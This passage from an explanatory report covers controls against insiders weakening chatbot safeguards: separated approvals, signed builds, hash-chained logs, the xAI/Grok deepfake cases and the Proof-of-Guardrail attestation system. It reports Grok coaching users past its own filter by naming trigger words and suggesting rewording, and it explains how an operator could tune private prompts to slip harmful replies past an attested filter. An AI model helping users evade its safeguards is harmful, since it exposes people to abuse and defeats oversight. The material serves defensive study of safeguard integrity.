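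Limits on credentials can't stop an employee whose job requires permission to change the code, and they can also fail through small mistakes in the settings that enforce them. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026) reported a related fault in four other repositories. Each had a rule meant to let only trusted accounts trigger a build, but it did not check account numbers strictly enough. Researchers from the security company Wiz obtained a number that passed and showed that they could change the code in one repository. AWS fixed the rule within 48 hours and checked its other public repositories. Wiz's *CodeBreach* advises using a separate, narrowly limited token for each build project, so that a thief can't use a stolen token elsewhere.

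Giving each safeguard file a named owner ensures that proposed changes reach someone who understands their effect. Without an owner, a programmer who knows nothing about the filter might approve a new threshold as routine. Booth and colleagues suggest that a group or team own each project. For a chatbot, the files with owners should include the system prompt, the filter settings and the safety tests.

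Ownership doesn't protect a safeguard if someone can change it through a file that isn't on the list. The Amazon intruder used a packaging script and a supposed backup, neither of which looks like part of a chatbot's instructions. The list therefore has to cover everything that can alter those instructions before release, as well as the list itself.

Requiring a second person to approve code changes prevents an employee, or a thief with one stolen account, from acting alone, but only if the repository rejects unapproved changes. Zenity Labs could not establish how the intruder's script change reached the main version of the code. If the repository had required a second person's approval for changes from every account, including automated ones, the intruder could not have added the change using only the stolen token, unless that token also allowed them to switch off the requirement.

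Review can still fail if someone bypasses it, as at xAI in May 2025, or approves a change without reading it. The author might also edit the change after approval, so the software should cancel the approval if even one character changes.

The NIST draft's example on review suggests that the code owner should approve changes made "by others", so a sole owner could change the file without anyone else's approval. A company can prevent this by requiring each change to have approval from a member of the owning team other than the person who wrote it.

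### Tests, builds and start-up checks

Automatic tests run after approval can catch a harmful change that the reviewer missed. When the change affects a safeguard, they should include the regression tests for refusals and legitimate requests, so that a lower refusal rate would stop the release even if the edit looked harmless.

Amazon's test builds did not contain the planted file, so no test on them could have found it. The company needs to test the finished public package that users receive, preferably on an isolated machine. It also needs to stop the author of a change from editing the tests for that change.

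The build service can then sign the package by adding a digital mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If somebody replaces the approved filter settings after the build, the signature no longer matches and the installer can reject the package. But a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. Amazon's own process built version 1.84.0 from altered code, so a signature from that process would have been valid. Anyone who steals the signing key can also make a fake package look official.

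A source record shows where a release came from. It should identify the exact version of the code, any other files that went into the package, and the service that built it. A release system can then check that every source was approved and reject the package if one was not.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification for secure releases, grades the build process that produces these records. According to SLSA's *Build: Track Basics*, Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, which helps with mistakes and documentation. Level 2 addresses tampering after the build by requiring a signed record from a hosted build service. Level 3 addresses tampering during the build by requiring a hardened build service.

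Even Level 3 might not have stopped the Amazon release, because the build service could have worked as intended while running the altered script. SLSA version 1.2 therefore adds a separate set of levels for source code, which cover its history and the enforcement of rules on changes. A source record also has to include files that the build downloads, because a record of only the main version of Amazon's code would have missed the file that contained the destructive text.

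The chatbot's software can compare the hashes of its files with a list of approved hashes when it starts. If an employee has edited the system prompt directly on the server, the software can either refuse to start or load the approved copy instead. SLSA's plans include a similar check for build machines, which would compare a machine's state with known good values at startup.

If the company automatically adds every release to the approved list, a release like 1.84.0 would pass the start-up check. The person who edits the files must not be able to edit the list. Booth and colleagues advise signing such integrity information or storing it separately from the release files. The check also misses settings that change while the chatbot is running, so the software should repeat it whenever it loads new ones. Even then, only the company can rely on the result, because users have no proof that the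 check took place.

### One engineer tries to lower a threshold

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has an output filter that scores each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and blocks any reply that scores below 0.9. An engineer wants to lower the threshold to 0.6, which would let through 35 more harmful replies a day, and describes the change as "tidy filter settings".

The table compares two systems, one where this engineer can also approve and release the change and one where other people or programs hold those powers.

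| Step | The engineer holds every power | Separate powers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The repository accepts the new value | The repository accepts the proposal and alerts the filter's owners |
| Approval | The engineer approves the change | The software asks another owner and shows both values, 0.9 and 0.6 |
| Tests | The refusal test fails, and the engineer removes it | The refusal test fails, and only the testing team can change it |
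| Build and release | The engineer starts the build and publishes it | The build service publishes only approved versions that passed the tests |
| Direct edit on the server | The engineer changes the file and its approved hash | The software finds the wrong hash and loads the approved file |

If the engineer held every power and released the change on Friday evening, the chatbot would have sent 105 more harmful replies by Monday evening. The signature would be valid and the source record accurate, because the company's own system would have released what its engineer approved. Someone might find the change in the log later, but no control would have prevented it.

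With separate powers, the engineer has to get past both the reviewer and the tests. Suppose that reviewers miss 20% of disguised changes like this one and the tests miss 10%. If the two fail independently, the chance that a change passes both is

$$0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.02,$$

or 2%. If the engineer can edit the tests, only the reviewer stands in the way and the chance rises to 20%.

The engineer should not choose the reviewer either. If five owners can approve the change and the engineer may ask them one after another until somebody agrees, the chance that at least one misses the problem is

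$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^5 \approx 0.67.$$

The software can keep the risk from review at 20% by choosing one owner at random and closing the proposal if that person rejects it. It also has to detect when the engineer resubmits the same change under another title.

These percentages are invented, and real reviewers may often miss the same things. A small team may also have too few people to give each power to a different person. The two most useful rules for it would then be that nobody can release their own change to a safeguard and nobody can change the tests alone.

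### Emergency access

A chatbot may start giving dangerous advice when only one engineer is on duty. Waiting for a second approval could then cause more harm than the risk of misuse. Companies therefore often create an emergency credential that lets one person bypass the normal process. A dishonest employee or a thief could use it to bypass every control at once.

The company can reduce this risk by limiting what the credential can do. At the pharmacy, the engineer on duty could switch off the chatbot, raise the filter's threshold or restore the last approved version. A higher threshold would block some legitimate replies, but customers would notice and complain. Lowering the threshold below its approved value would still require a second person, whom the company could keep on call.

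Returning to an old version can be unsafe because that version may lack a refusal rule the company added later. Booth and colleagues suggest safeguards against unauthorised returns to earlier versions, and ways to restore the last working version after a failed update. An emergency credential should therefore work only with versions the company still approves.

If the company does let one person loosen a filter in an emergency, the change should expire automatically unless someone else approves it. If it expired after 24 hours, the pharmacy's lower threshold would let through at most 35 more harmful replies. Each use should immediately alert someone outside the engineer's team, because if nobody monitors the emergency route, it soon becomes the easiest way to make ordinary changes.

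Booth and colleagues recommend recording requests for exceptions and whether they were approved or rejected, and regularly reviewing the exceptions a company has granted. For emergency access, the review should happen the next working day and examine what changed and why the engineer needed the access.

A repair can require a second approval and still be quick. Zenity Labs noted that three people reviewed Amazon's removal of the altered packaging script, more than was usual for the repository. Amazon released the corrected version about four and a half hours after the removal. It has not said how long it took to find the problem or arrange the reviews, so the whole response may have taken longer.

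### Collusion

Separating powers does not stop two people from weakening a safeguard together. If the engineer can choose the reviewer, one willing colleague is enough. If the software picks one of five owners at random and only one would collude, that owner gets the request one time in five. The other four might still approve it by mistake, but they might also report it.

If another team controls the tests, the engineer and a dishonest reviewer need either a third person's help or a change that the tests miss. The company could also require a third approval for changes to the most serious safeguards, such as a filter for weapons questions. A third approval would be excessive for a garden shop's topic rule, and reviewers who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

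One person who controls two accounts can also do what two colluding employees could. The company should therefore link each approval to a real employee and bar shared and automated accounts from approving safeguard changes. It should also require a physical security key for each approval, so that two stolen passwords are not enough to approve a change.

Two determined insiders may still succeed, so the company needs a way to find the change afterwards. Someone outside the team should regularly compare the change log with the settings in use. They should also repeat the refusal tests on the live chatbot, because two people hiding a change would probably give a plausible reason for it in the log.

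## xAI, 2025–2026: who can stop an authorised weakening

A second approver can stop one employee from weakening a safeguard, but can't stop the executives who appoint the approver. If they want a looser rule, the change goes through the normal process and is logged as authorised. Several lawsuits accuse xAI's leaders of weakening or neglecting safeguards in this way. xAI is now part of Musk's SpaceX and has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, but most of the disputed events predate the new name.

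### Sexualised images of real people

Virginia's attorney general alleges that xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users in December 2025 (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, 2026). People on X could then tag Grok, ask it to undress someone in a photograph, and see the result posted publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate appears in Virginia's complaint, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days, but at the complaint's rate of one image of a child every 41 seconds, 23,000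 images would take about 11 days.

In a smaller study of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, the research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Google's Gemini model classified 2% as showing people who looked 18 or younger, though this classification is only a rough guide to age.

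A sexualised image is not always illegal or unwanted. On 1 January, Musk asked Grok to alter an image to show him in a bikini. But a filter can't determine from the photograph and the request alone whether the person shown agreed, so a chatbot has to refuse such edits for all real people or confirm consent in some other way.

Virginia alleges that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users, and that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the limits on image and video generation. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that the safeguards "were removed, or never built". The difference matters for prevention because a change log can show who removed a safeguard but has no entry for one that was never built.

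Part of Virginia's evidence comes from system prompt material that the state could quote in court because xAI had published it. The material told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Such a line can have an innocent reason, since people often call adult women girls and a chatbot that ignored this would refuse many ordinary requests. In a tool that can produce sexual images, however, mistaking a minor for an adult does far more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

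### Successive limits and their gaps

The table sets the main restrictions beside reports of what users could still do.

| Date | Restriction | Reported or alleged gap |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | Only paying users could edit images on X | Subscribers could continue, and the separate Grok app and website stayed free |
| 14–15 January 2026 | X said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing, partly by blocking requests according to country | On the morning of 15 January, users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make swimwear images |
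| By November 2026 | The company said it was still testing and adjusting its protections | A Virginia test account still obtained sexualised versions of ordinary photographs |

The first restriction limited the tool to paying users without changing what it would produce. Paying users may be easier to identify, which could deter some abuse. But Virginia alleges that the change raised X's revenue from mobile in-app purchases by 18% in a single day, so that the company earned more from a feature it was supposed to be containing.

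The January block was a real content restriction, but it reportedly applied to Grok's public replies on X and not to the Grok Assistant there, according to a law firm's summary, Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026). Anyone who tested only the public replies would have concluded that the fault was fixed.

The checks have limits. Those on 15 January took place within hours of the announcement, when X may not have finished releasing the change. The November test came from a party to a lawsuit, and the coverage gives no success rate. Even so, the test showed that when a filter blocked a request, Grok helped users get past it by explaining which words had triggered it and suggesting other wording.

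A better check would be to send the same requests through X, the assistant, the app and the website after every change. The requests would use photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, and some would ask for harmless edits, such as a new background.

### Investigations without a verdict

The UK regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). British law therefore requires a form of change control that executives cannot waive, although the company writes the assessment itself.

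The case was still open on 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed the problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on it, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

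The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to X in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok, which shows that a company that chooses what its risk report covers can leave out the feature most in need of scrutiny. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

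In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January. Their requests included letting all X users decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. California began an investigation the same month. Baltimore sued in March, and Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November.

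The company blames the users who requested the images, telling the Associated Press that it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The US Justice Department argued in August that users alone were responsible, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*. Refusal policies exist because some users will make harmful requests, so the fact that users chose to make these images doesn't settle whether the company took reasonable precautions.

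### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who later led its tools for post-training research, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026. He alleges xAI fired him for repeatedly warning that Grok's safeguards were inadequate. Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, reports that Kim's warnings covered discrimination and information about weapons of mass destruction.

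Kim's main accusations are against Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who supervised him. He claims that Ba ignored Musk's instructions to follow the law and test models properly, and retaliated against employees who wanted stronger safeguards. He also alleges that Ba misrepresented a programming model, Grok Code 1, to avoid testing required by EU rules. According to the complaint, as quoted in Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, Ba made clear that he cared more about a new model's performance than its safety, and Musk had to intervene.

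Kim planned to present his findings in the week of 15 September 2025. He says Ba dismissed him before he could. Mint says Kim's employment ended in October, which could mean he stayed on the payroll for some weeks. Ba left xAI in February 2026 and now teaches at the University of Toronto.

Kim wants damages and a declaration that the companies broke California's laws protecting employees who report unlawful or unsafe practices. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had responded publicly by 11 June, so the coverage gives only Kim's side. He now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and he filed the case days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation. Both facts give him reasons to want attention for his account, though they don't make it false.

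Kim describes Musk as insisting on tests that a subordinate tried to avoid, while Virginia describes him as pressing staff to loosen limits. Both accounts could be true, because Kim left before the image controversy and the two complaints mostly concern different products. If they are, xAI's safeguards depended on what Musk wanted for each product.

### Decisions, broken promises and tampering

A company may lawfully let its chatbot discuss more than its competitors' chatbots do. xAI marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. People can dislike that choice, but xAI announced it and users could choose another chatbot. Even an openly announced decision can't make illegal content lawful.

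A company breaches its stated policy when it loosens a rule, or fails to enforce it, while still telling the public that the rule applies. Virginia and Oregon accuse xAI and X of doing this by advertising "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. If the states are right, the people responsible had all the internal permission they needed.

Insider tampering requires someone to act without that permission, as xAI says happened when someone edited Grok's prompt in May 2025.

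| | Lawful product decision | Breach of stated policy | Insider tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority inside the company | Yes | Often yes | No |
| What the public hears | The new rule, or nothing that contradicts it | The old, stricter rule | The old rule, until the company finds the change |
| What can stop or expose it | Objections from staff and customers | Outside tests, regulators and courts | Access limits, second approval and monitoring |

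Kim's allegations about Ba are harder to classify. If Kim is right, Ba could release models but had no permission to skip the tests. Whether skipping them counts as tampering depends on who had the authority to waive a test, which is hard to establish if the company never wrote it down.

### Who can refuse a release

The company should record in advance who owns each refusal policy, who may loosen it, and which public promises depend on it. Anyone who wanted Grok to assume good intent about the word "teenage" would then have to explain how the change fits the promise of zero tolerance. Executives could still approve the change, but they couldn't later claim that nobody had noticed the conflict.

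Assigning an owner does not help much if the owner can only advise. An independent reviewer needs the power to hold back a release until specified tests pass, and the head of the product must not control the reviewer's pay or dismissal. By Kim's account, he had neither that power nor that protection, and the manager whose decisions he criticised could stop his presentation and dismiss him.

In February 2026, former employees told The Verge that little remained of safety work at xAI. Musk replied that safety is everyone's job there. Sharing the responsibility may keep engineers thinking about safety, but it doesn't establish who can block a release. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly have tested each version of Grok across every product, even with the chief executive's full support.

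A board committee can protect the reviewer by requiring its consent before anyone dismisses the reviewer or overrules a failed test. This protection is weak at a company whose founder controls the board, but it still forces the founder to overrule the reviewer openly and leave a record, which is harder than letting a subordinate drop a test from the schedule.

Employees also need a way to report a weakened safeguard without going through the manager who ordered it. The report should reach someone who can inspect the settings and delay a release, since a channel that leads only to the personnel department may protect the employee but leave the safeguard weakened. Legal protection against retaliation is also limited, because even if Kim wins his case, a court can compensate him only long after the releases he objected to.

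### Insider-risk programmes and logs

An insider-risk programme is meant to prevent or detect misuse by people with legitimate access. It typically combines background checks, limits on access, alerts for unusual activity and quick removal of access when someone leaves. For a chatbot, the system might alert security staff when an engineer who normally works on billing opens the filter settings at three in the morning.

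Management uses these programmes to monitor employees, so they work poorly against managers. They can also make an authorised weakening harder to expose, because an engineer who copies test results to show that a safeguard has failed looks much like one who is stealing documents. The company should therefore let staff use the reporting channel without triggering an investigation. Somebody outside the management chain should review any case against an employee who has recently reported a safety problem.

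The programme should also cover executives and the security staff who run it. They often have the widest access, and junior colleagues find their requests for exceptions the hardest to refuse.

Logs can hold managers to account only if managers can't rewrite them. One method links each entry to the one before it. If $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$ and $H$ is a hash function, the software calculates

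$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

Suppose the log has 100 entries and a manager deletes the words "refusal test failed" from entry 40. The hash of entry 40 changes, and so does every hash after it. The manager could recalculate all of them, so the company must regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. The auditor can then see that the log no longer matches the hash they received, without having read the log's contents.

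This method protects what is in the log, but it can't reveal a decision that nobody entered. The software that releases a change should therefore write the entry itself and attach the test results. The log should also include decisions to release without a test. It should cover employee-only versions with fewer safeguards too, because staff can otherwise come to treat an unrestricted version as normal and release it with little thought.

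### What an outside auditor could find

An outside auditor can compare a company's promises with its log and the behaviour of the live chatbot. For Grok, the auditor would have compared the zero-tolerance policy with the published prompt, then tested the image tool in each product.

Which changes the auditor reads makes a large difference. Suppose a company makes 200 safeguard changes in a year and five of them secretly break its stated policy. If the auditor reads 20 changes at random, the chance of missing all five is

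$$\frac{\binom{195}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}} \approx 0.59.$$

Suppose that only 40 of the 200 changes loosened a safeguard, and that the five are among them. An auditor who reads 20 of those 40, the same amount of reading as before, has about a 2.4% chance of missing all five. The auditor has to identify the loosening changes from test results, because an author who wants to hide one will describe it as routine.

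Audits have familiar weaknesses because the company usually pays the auditor, defines the task and decides what to publish. X's risk reports show how much a narrow scope can hide, so the audit contract should let the auditor add products to the scope that management left out. It should also let the auditor report directly to the board and, where the law provides for it, to a regulator. An annual audit would still have come too late for an episode whose worst phase lasted less than two weeks.

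### What the law requires

Few laws deal specifically with chatbot safeguards. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary and helps developers show they meet binding duties under the AI Act. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of the most capable models. The White House accord of September 2026, which xAI also signed, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

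| Rule | Binding? | Insiders, internal controls or audit |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | No, though the AI Act duties behind it are | Protection of models against insiders, clear responsibility for severe risks, some external evaluation |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | A published framework that covers internal governance and the security of unreleased models, an anonymous reporting channel, and no retaliation for covered reports |
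| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for very large platforms such as X | Annual risk assessments and independent audits |

The code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern severe dangers such as help with weapons of mass destruction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its whistleblower rules would not protect an engineer who reported that a shop's chatbot had lost its topic restriction. SB 53 took effect more than three months after the dismissal that Kim describes, and he relies on older California labour law. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but not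 to hire an auditor.

The Digital Services Act imposes the strongest audit duty in the table, but that duty applies to X as a platform. A company that offers only a small chatbot has no such duty.

An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in early December 2026, so executives can no longer legally authorise such a tool there. Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the best answer while regulators have yet to enforce existing ones against X. Her objection is reasonable, but a specific ban is easier to apply than a duty to assess risks properly, because a regulator can test the product without first judging the quality of a risk report.

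None of these rules requires a company to keep an ordinary topic restriction. Consumer protection law can still apply to what the company tells customers about its restrictions, and Virginia and Oregon are using it to challenge xAI's claims about its safeguards. For example, if a pharmacy chain let its chatbot start discussing medicine doses but still advertised that the chatbot never does so, a state could sue over the advertisement.

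## An experiment in proving that a filter ran

If a state sued the pharmacy over its advertisement, both sides would need to know which rules the chatbot had been following. The company's published policy can't prove this, because publishing a rule doesn't make the software apply it. A published system prompt has the same weakness. In July 2025, for example, Grok was following text that was missing from xAI's public copy. The company's logs are also weak evidence for outsiders, since the company writes them.

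*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system meant to give users evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word. The system attaches a signed record to a reply so that the user can confirm that a particular filter, which the paper calls a "guardrail", handled it.

The project web page for Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates the problem with an invented company called ALICE. Its chatbot is advertised as giving fact-checked answers about investments. The operator has switched off the fact-checker and privately told the chatbot to exaggerate the returns on ALICE shares, but a customer sees only a confident recommendation to buy them.

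Real services also differ from their descriptions. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. Almost 46% of the connections tested failed a check of the model's identity. Such resellers are probably less reliable than a large company's own chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

### From the program to the signature

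Proof-of-Guardrail relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a machine where code runs in isolation. The operator can start a program there but can't read or change its memory while it runs. The environment can also issue an attestation, a signed statement identifying the code that ran in it.

Suppose a garden shop uses the system and a customer asks whether to mix bleach with vinegar to clean a shed. The process has six steps.

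1. The shop combines the filter and its settings in one program, $f$, and publishes the source code. Every message, reply and request to use a tool has to pass through $f$.
2. The hardware loads $f$ and calculates its measurement, the hash $m = \text{Hash}(f)$.
3. The shop loads the private part of its chatbot, including the system prompt. This part stays secret and doesn't affect $m$.
4. The customer sends the message, $x$. The chatbot drafts an answer, the filter checks it, and $f$ releases the reply, $r$, which advises against mixing the two.
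5. The program calculates the commitment $d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$, which ties the reply to the message.
6. The trusted execution environment signs the measurement and the commitment together, $\sigma = \text{Sign}(m, d)$, with a key that the shop cannot use.

The customer receives the reply and the attestation, and software on the customer's device makes three checks. It confirms that the signature comes from genuine hardware, in this case Amazon's. It compares $m$ with the value expected for the published program. Finally, it calculates $\text{Hash}(x, r)$ from the message and reply on the screen and compares the result with $d$.

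If someone at the shop changes one line of the filter, such as its threshold, the hardware calculates a different $m$. The signature is still valid and the commitment still matches, but the measurement check fails.

If someone changes the reply from "No" to "Yes" after it leaves the protected area, the measurement is still correct, but the hash of the altered reply doesn't match $d$. Replacing $d$ with the new hash would invalidate the signature, which covers the original $d$.

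Jin and colleagues simulated these kinds of tampering.

| What the researchers changed | Check that failed | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the filter's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The reply shown to the user | Commitment | 100 of 100 |

The results confirm that the software makes the three comparisons correctly. They don't show how often a real attempt to cheat would succeed, because any sound hash and signature would catch all these changes, and a dishonest operator would look for something the checks don't cover.

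### Where the expected measurement comes from

The measurement check is only as reliable as the value the customer compares $m$ with. If the customer copies that value from the shop's website, the shop can weaken the filter and post the new program's measurement. It is safer for the customer to build the program from its public source code and calculate the value, or to get the value from someone who has done so.

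Even then, somebody has to read the code, because attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. They built a protected relay for messages between AI agents and models, and kept the part that users have to trust to 851 lines. When they planted ten faults in it, one AI coding assistant found eight and another found all ten. The program in Proof-of-Guardrail is far larger because the measured package includes a small operating system and several software libraries.

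Every update also changes the measurement. The measurement in the example conversation in Jin and colleagues' paper begins with 5760ec, while the one on the project page begins with 998908, probably because they belong to different versions of the demonstration. A customer can't tell from the new number whether the operator fixed a spelling mistake or removed a rule, so each new version needs another review.

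Few customers will compare hashes by hand, but an app could do it for them. The check took about 5 milliseconds in the experiment, so the app could run it on every reply. The app would have to come from someone other than the operator, who could otherwise make it report a pass even when the check failed.

### What the demonstration left out

The researchers also ran the system as a Telegram chatbot. That version leaves the customer's message out of the commitment, so $d = \text{Hash}(r)$. The attestation then shows that the filter handled the reply, but not which message the reply answered.

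The garden shop's chatbot replied "Yes, that is safe" to a question about soap and water. Someone could send that reply to the customer who asked about bleach and vinegar, and all three checks would pass. If the commitment included $x$, the third check would fail because the question is different.

Even when the signed record includes the message, an operator can reuse an old reply to an identical question. To prevent this, the customer's software can send a fresh random number with each message and require the record to contain it. Guan offers this as an option in AEX, a related system. Amazon's attestations also contain a timestamp, which helps reveal old ones.

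An attestation covers only the reply it accompanies. In the Telegram demonstration, users who want the full record have to request it with a command. If proof is optional, a dishonest operator could run the filter only for people who are likely to ask for proof. The customer's software therefore needs to require an attestation with every reply and treat a missing one as a failed check. AEX lets software mark attestation as required, and the service must then return an error if it can't provide one.

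### Speed

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can use tools, running on GPT-5.1. The protected program ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution environment. They tested two filters separately: Llama Guard 3, which checks for unsafe content, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

| Task | Ordinary machine | Protected program | Added time |
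|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a reply, unsafe-content test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Checking with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing a reply, factual test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Checking with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Creating the attestation | none | 98 ms | |

The protection added 25% to 38% to the time each task took, which the researchers attribute to encryption and to the extra relays that carry data in and out of the protected area. With Llama Guard, writing, checking and attesting took about 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for writing and checking on an ordinary machine, a difference a customer might barely notice. Loki took 16 seconds even without protection, so in a fact-checked chatbot the filter itself causes more delay than the protection does.

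These percentages are rough because reply times varied greatly. In the first test, the standard deviation of the protected reply time was 1,663 milliseconds, more than half the average. The paper also gives an overall increase of 34%, but the mean of its four percentages is about 30%.

The researchers switched off streaming, in which a chatbot displays its answer as it writes, to make the filters easier to apply. Customers would therefore have to wait for the whole reply, which could annoy them more than the extra second.

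### Why the machine cost 18.5 times as much

The protected program ran on an Amazon machine that costs $0.192 an hour. The researchers compared it with a very small one at $0.0104 an hour, which is enough to run OpenClaw without protection:

$$\frac{0.192}{0.0104} \approx 18.5.$$

Most of this ratio comes from needing a larger machine. The protected area must hold the filter, its libraries and an operating system in memory, and the small machine doesn't have room for them. An operator whose chatbot already needed a machine costing $0.096 an hour would pay twice as much for the protected version, rather than 18.5 times.

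*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which also used Nitro Enclaves, compares more similar machines. It lists the same $0.19 hourly price for that type of machine without protection, and its larger machine cost $0.38 with or without protection. Protection doubled the hourly price of running a language model on the same number of processor cores, because part of the machine's capacity had to stay outside the protected area and the larger machine was needed to make up for it.

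For a small operator, the absolute amounts are more useful than the ratio. The two machines in Jin and colleagues' comparison cost about $138 and $7.50 to rent for 30 days. Neither amount includes the fees for GPT-5.1 or the filter's model, which ran elsewhere. For a busy chatbot, those fees could be much larger than either rent.

### Valid proof, unsafe reply

An attestation can show that the filter ran even when the filter should have blocked the reply. In the researchers' own test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content. The customer could receive valid proof with each unsafe item that the filter missed. About 41% of the items Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe were safe.

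Loki did better at its own task, catching 81% of false statements, but it also judged 39% of true ones to be false. Jin and colleagues say that operators should not advertise proof of execution as proof of safety. Their aim was to prove that a filter ran, and an operator could put a better filter in the same program.

Because the filter is published, an operator who wants to mislead customers can study its code and adjust the private instructions until harmful replies get past it. The paper gives the example of a financial news agent that offers false advice with a valid attestation.

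The attestation also doesn't prove that Llama Guard's model examined the reply, because the model did not run in the protected area. The program sent the text to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and acted on the answer. The measurement covers the instructions for making that request and handling the answer, but not the computer that produced the answer.

A program can check that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter, but it can't check what happens after that. Wang and Tian (2026) warn in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that a gateway of this kind could use a cheaper model than the customer requested and still return a normal-looking answer. There is no sign that this happened in the experiment. Running the filter's model inside the protected area would remove the doubt, but would need a more powerful machine.

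GPT-5.1 was also outside the protected area. If its developer released an update that refused fewer harmful requests, the measurement would stay the same. The attestation would then cover only one safeguard, the filter, which missed nearly half of the unsafe content in the test.

### The system prompt can change unnoticed

The largest gap for topic restrictions is in the third step, when the operator loads the private part of the chatbot after the hardware has measured the program. Jin and colleagues designed it this way because many companies regard their system prompts as trade secrets.

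Suppose the garden shop's rule about discussing only garden tools is in the private prompt and an employee deletes it. A visitor then asks for a Python program and gets one. The filter checks the reply for unsafe content and correctly finds none. The visitor's proof that the filter ran is still valid, even though the topic restriction is gone. The measurement matches because the public program hasn't changed, the commitment matches because nobody altered the reply, and the signature is valid.

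Sahara AI claims in its announcement, *ClawGuard*, that the tool guarantees "honesty about what is running". That claim is fair for the public program, but too broad for a chatbot whose instructions can change without affecting the attestation.

An operator could move the topic rule into the measured program. In the ALICE example, the program adds a published instruction to give balanced information and recommend a licensed adviser, followed by the company's private prompt. Nobody can remove the published instruction without changing $m$. But the private prompt can contradict it, and the customer can't know which instruction the model will follow.

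A topic filter would be harder to undermine if it did not depend on the system prompt, as GovTech's does. The shop could write the filter's scope into the measured program as a published sentence about tools, deliveries and returns. The filter would then keep working whatever happened to the private prompt. The shop would have to reveal its topic rule, but that rule is hardly a secret.

Where the instructions must stay private, the attestation could include a hash of them. Wang and Tian do something similar for the rules that govern which company's model may receive a request. Those rules change too often to be part of the measured program, so the program loads them later and includes their hashes in a signed record. Applied to a chatbot, the commitment would become

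$$d = \text{Hash}\big(x,\; r,\; \text{Hash}(A, u)\big),$$

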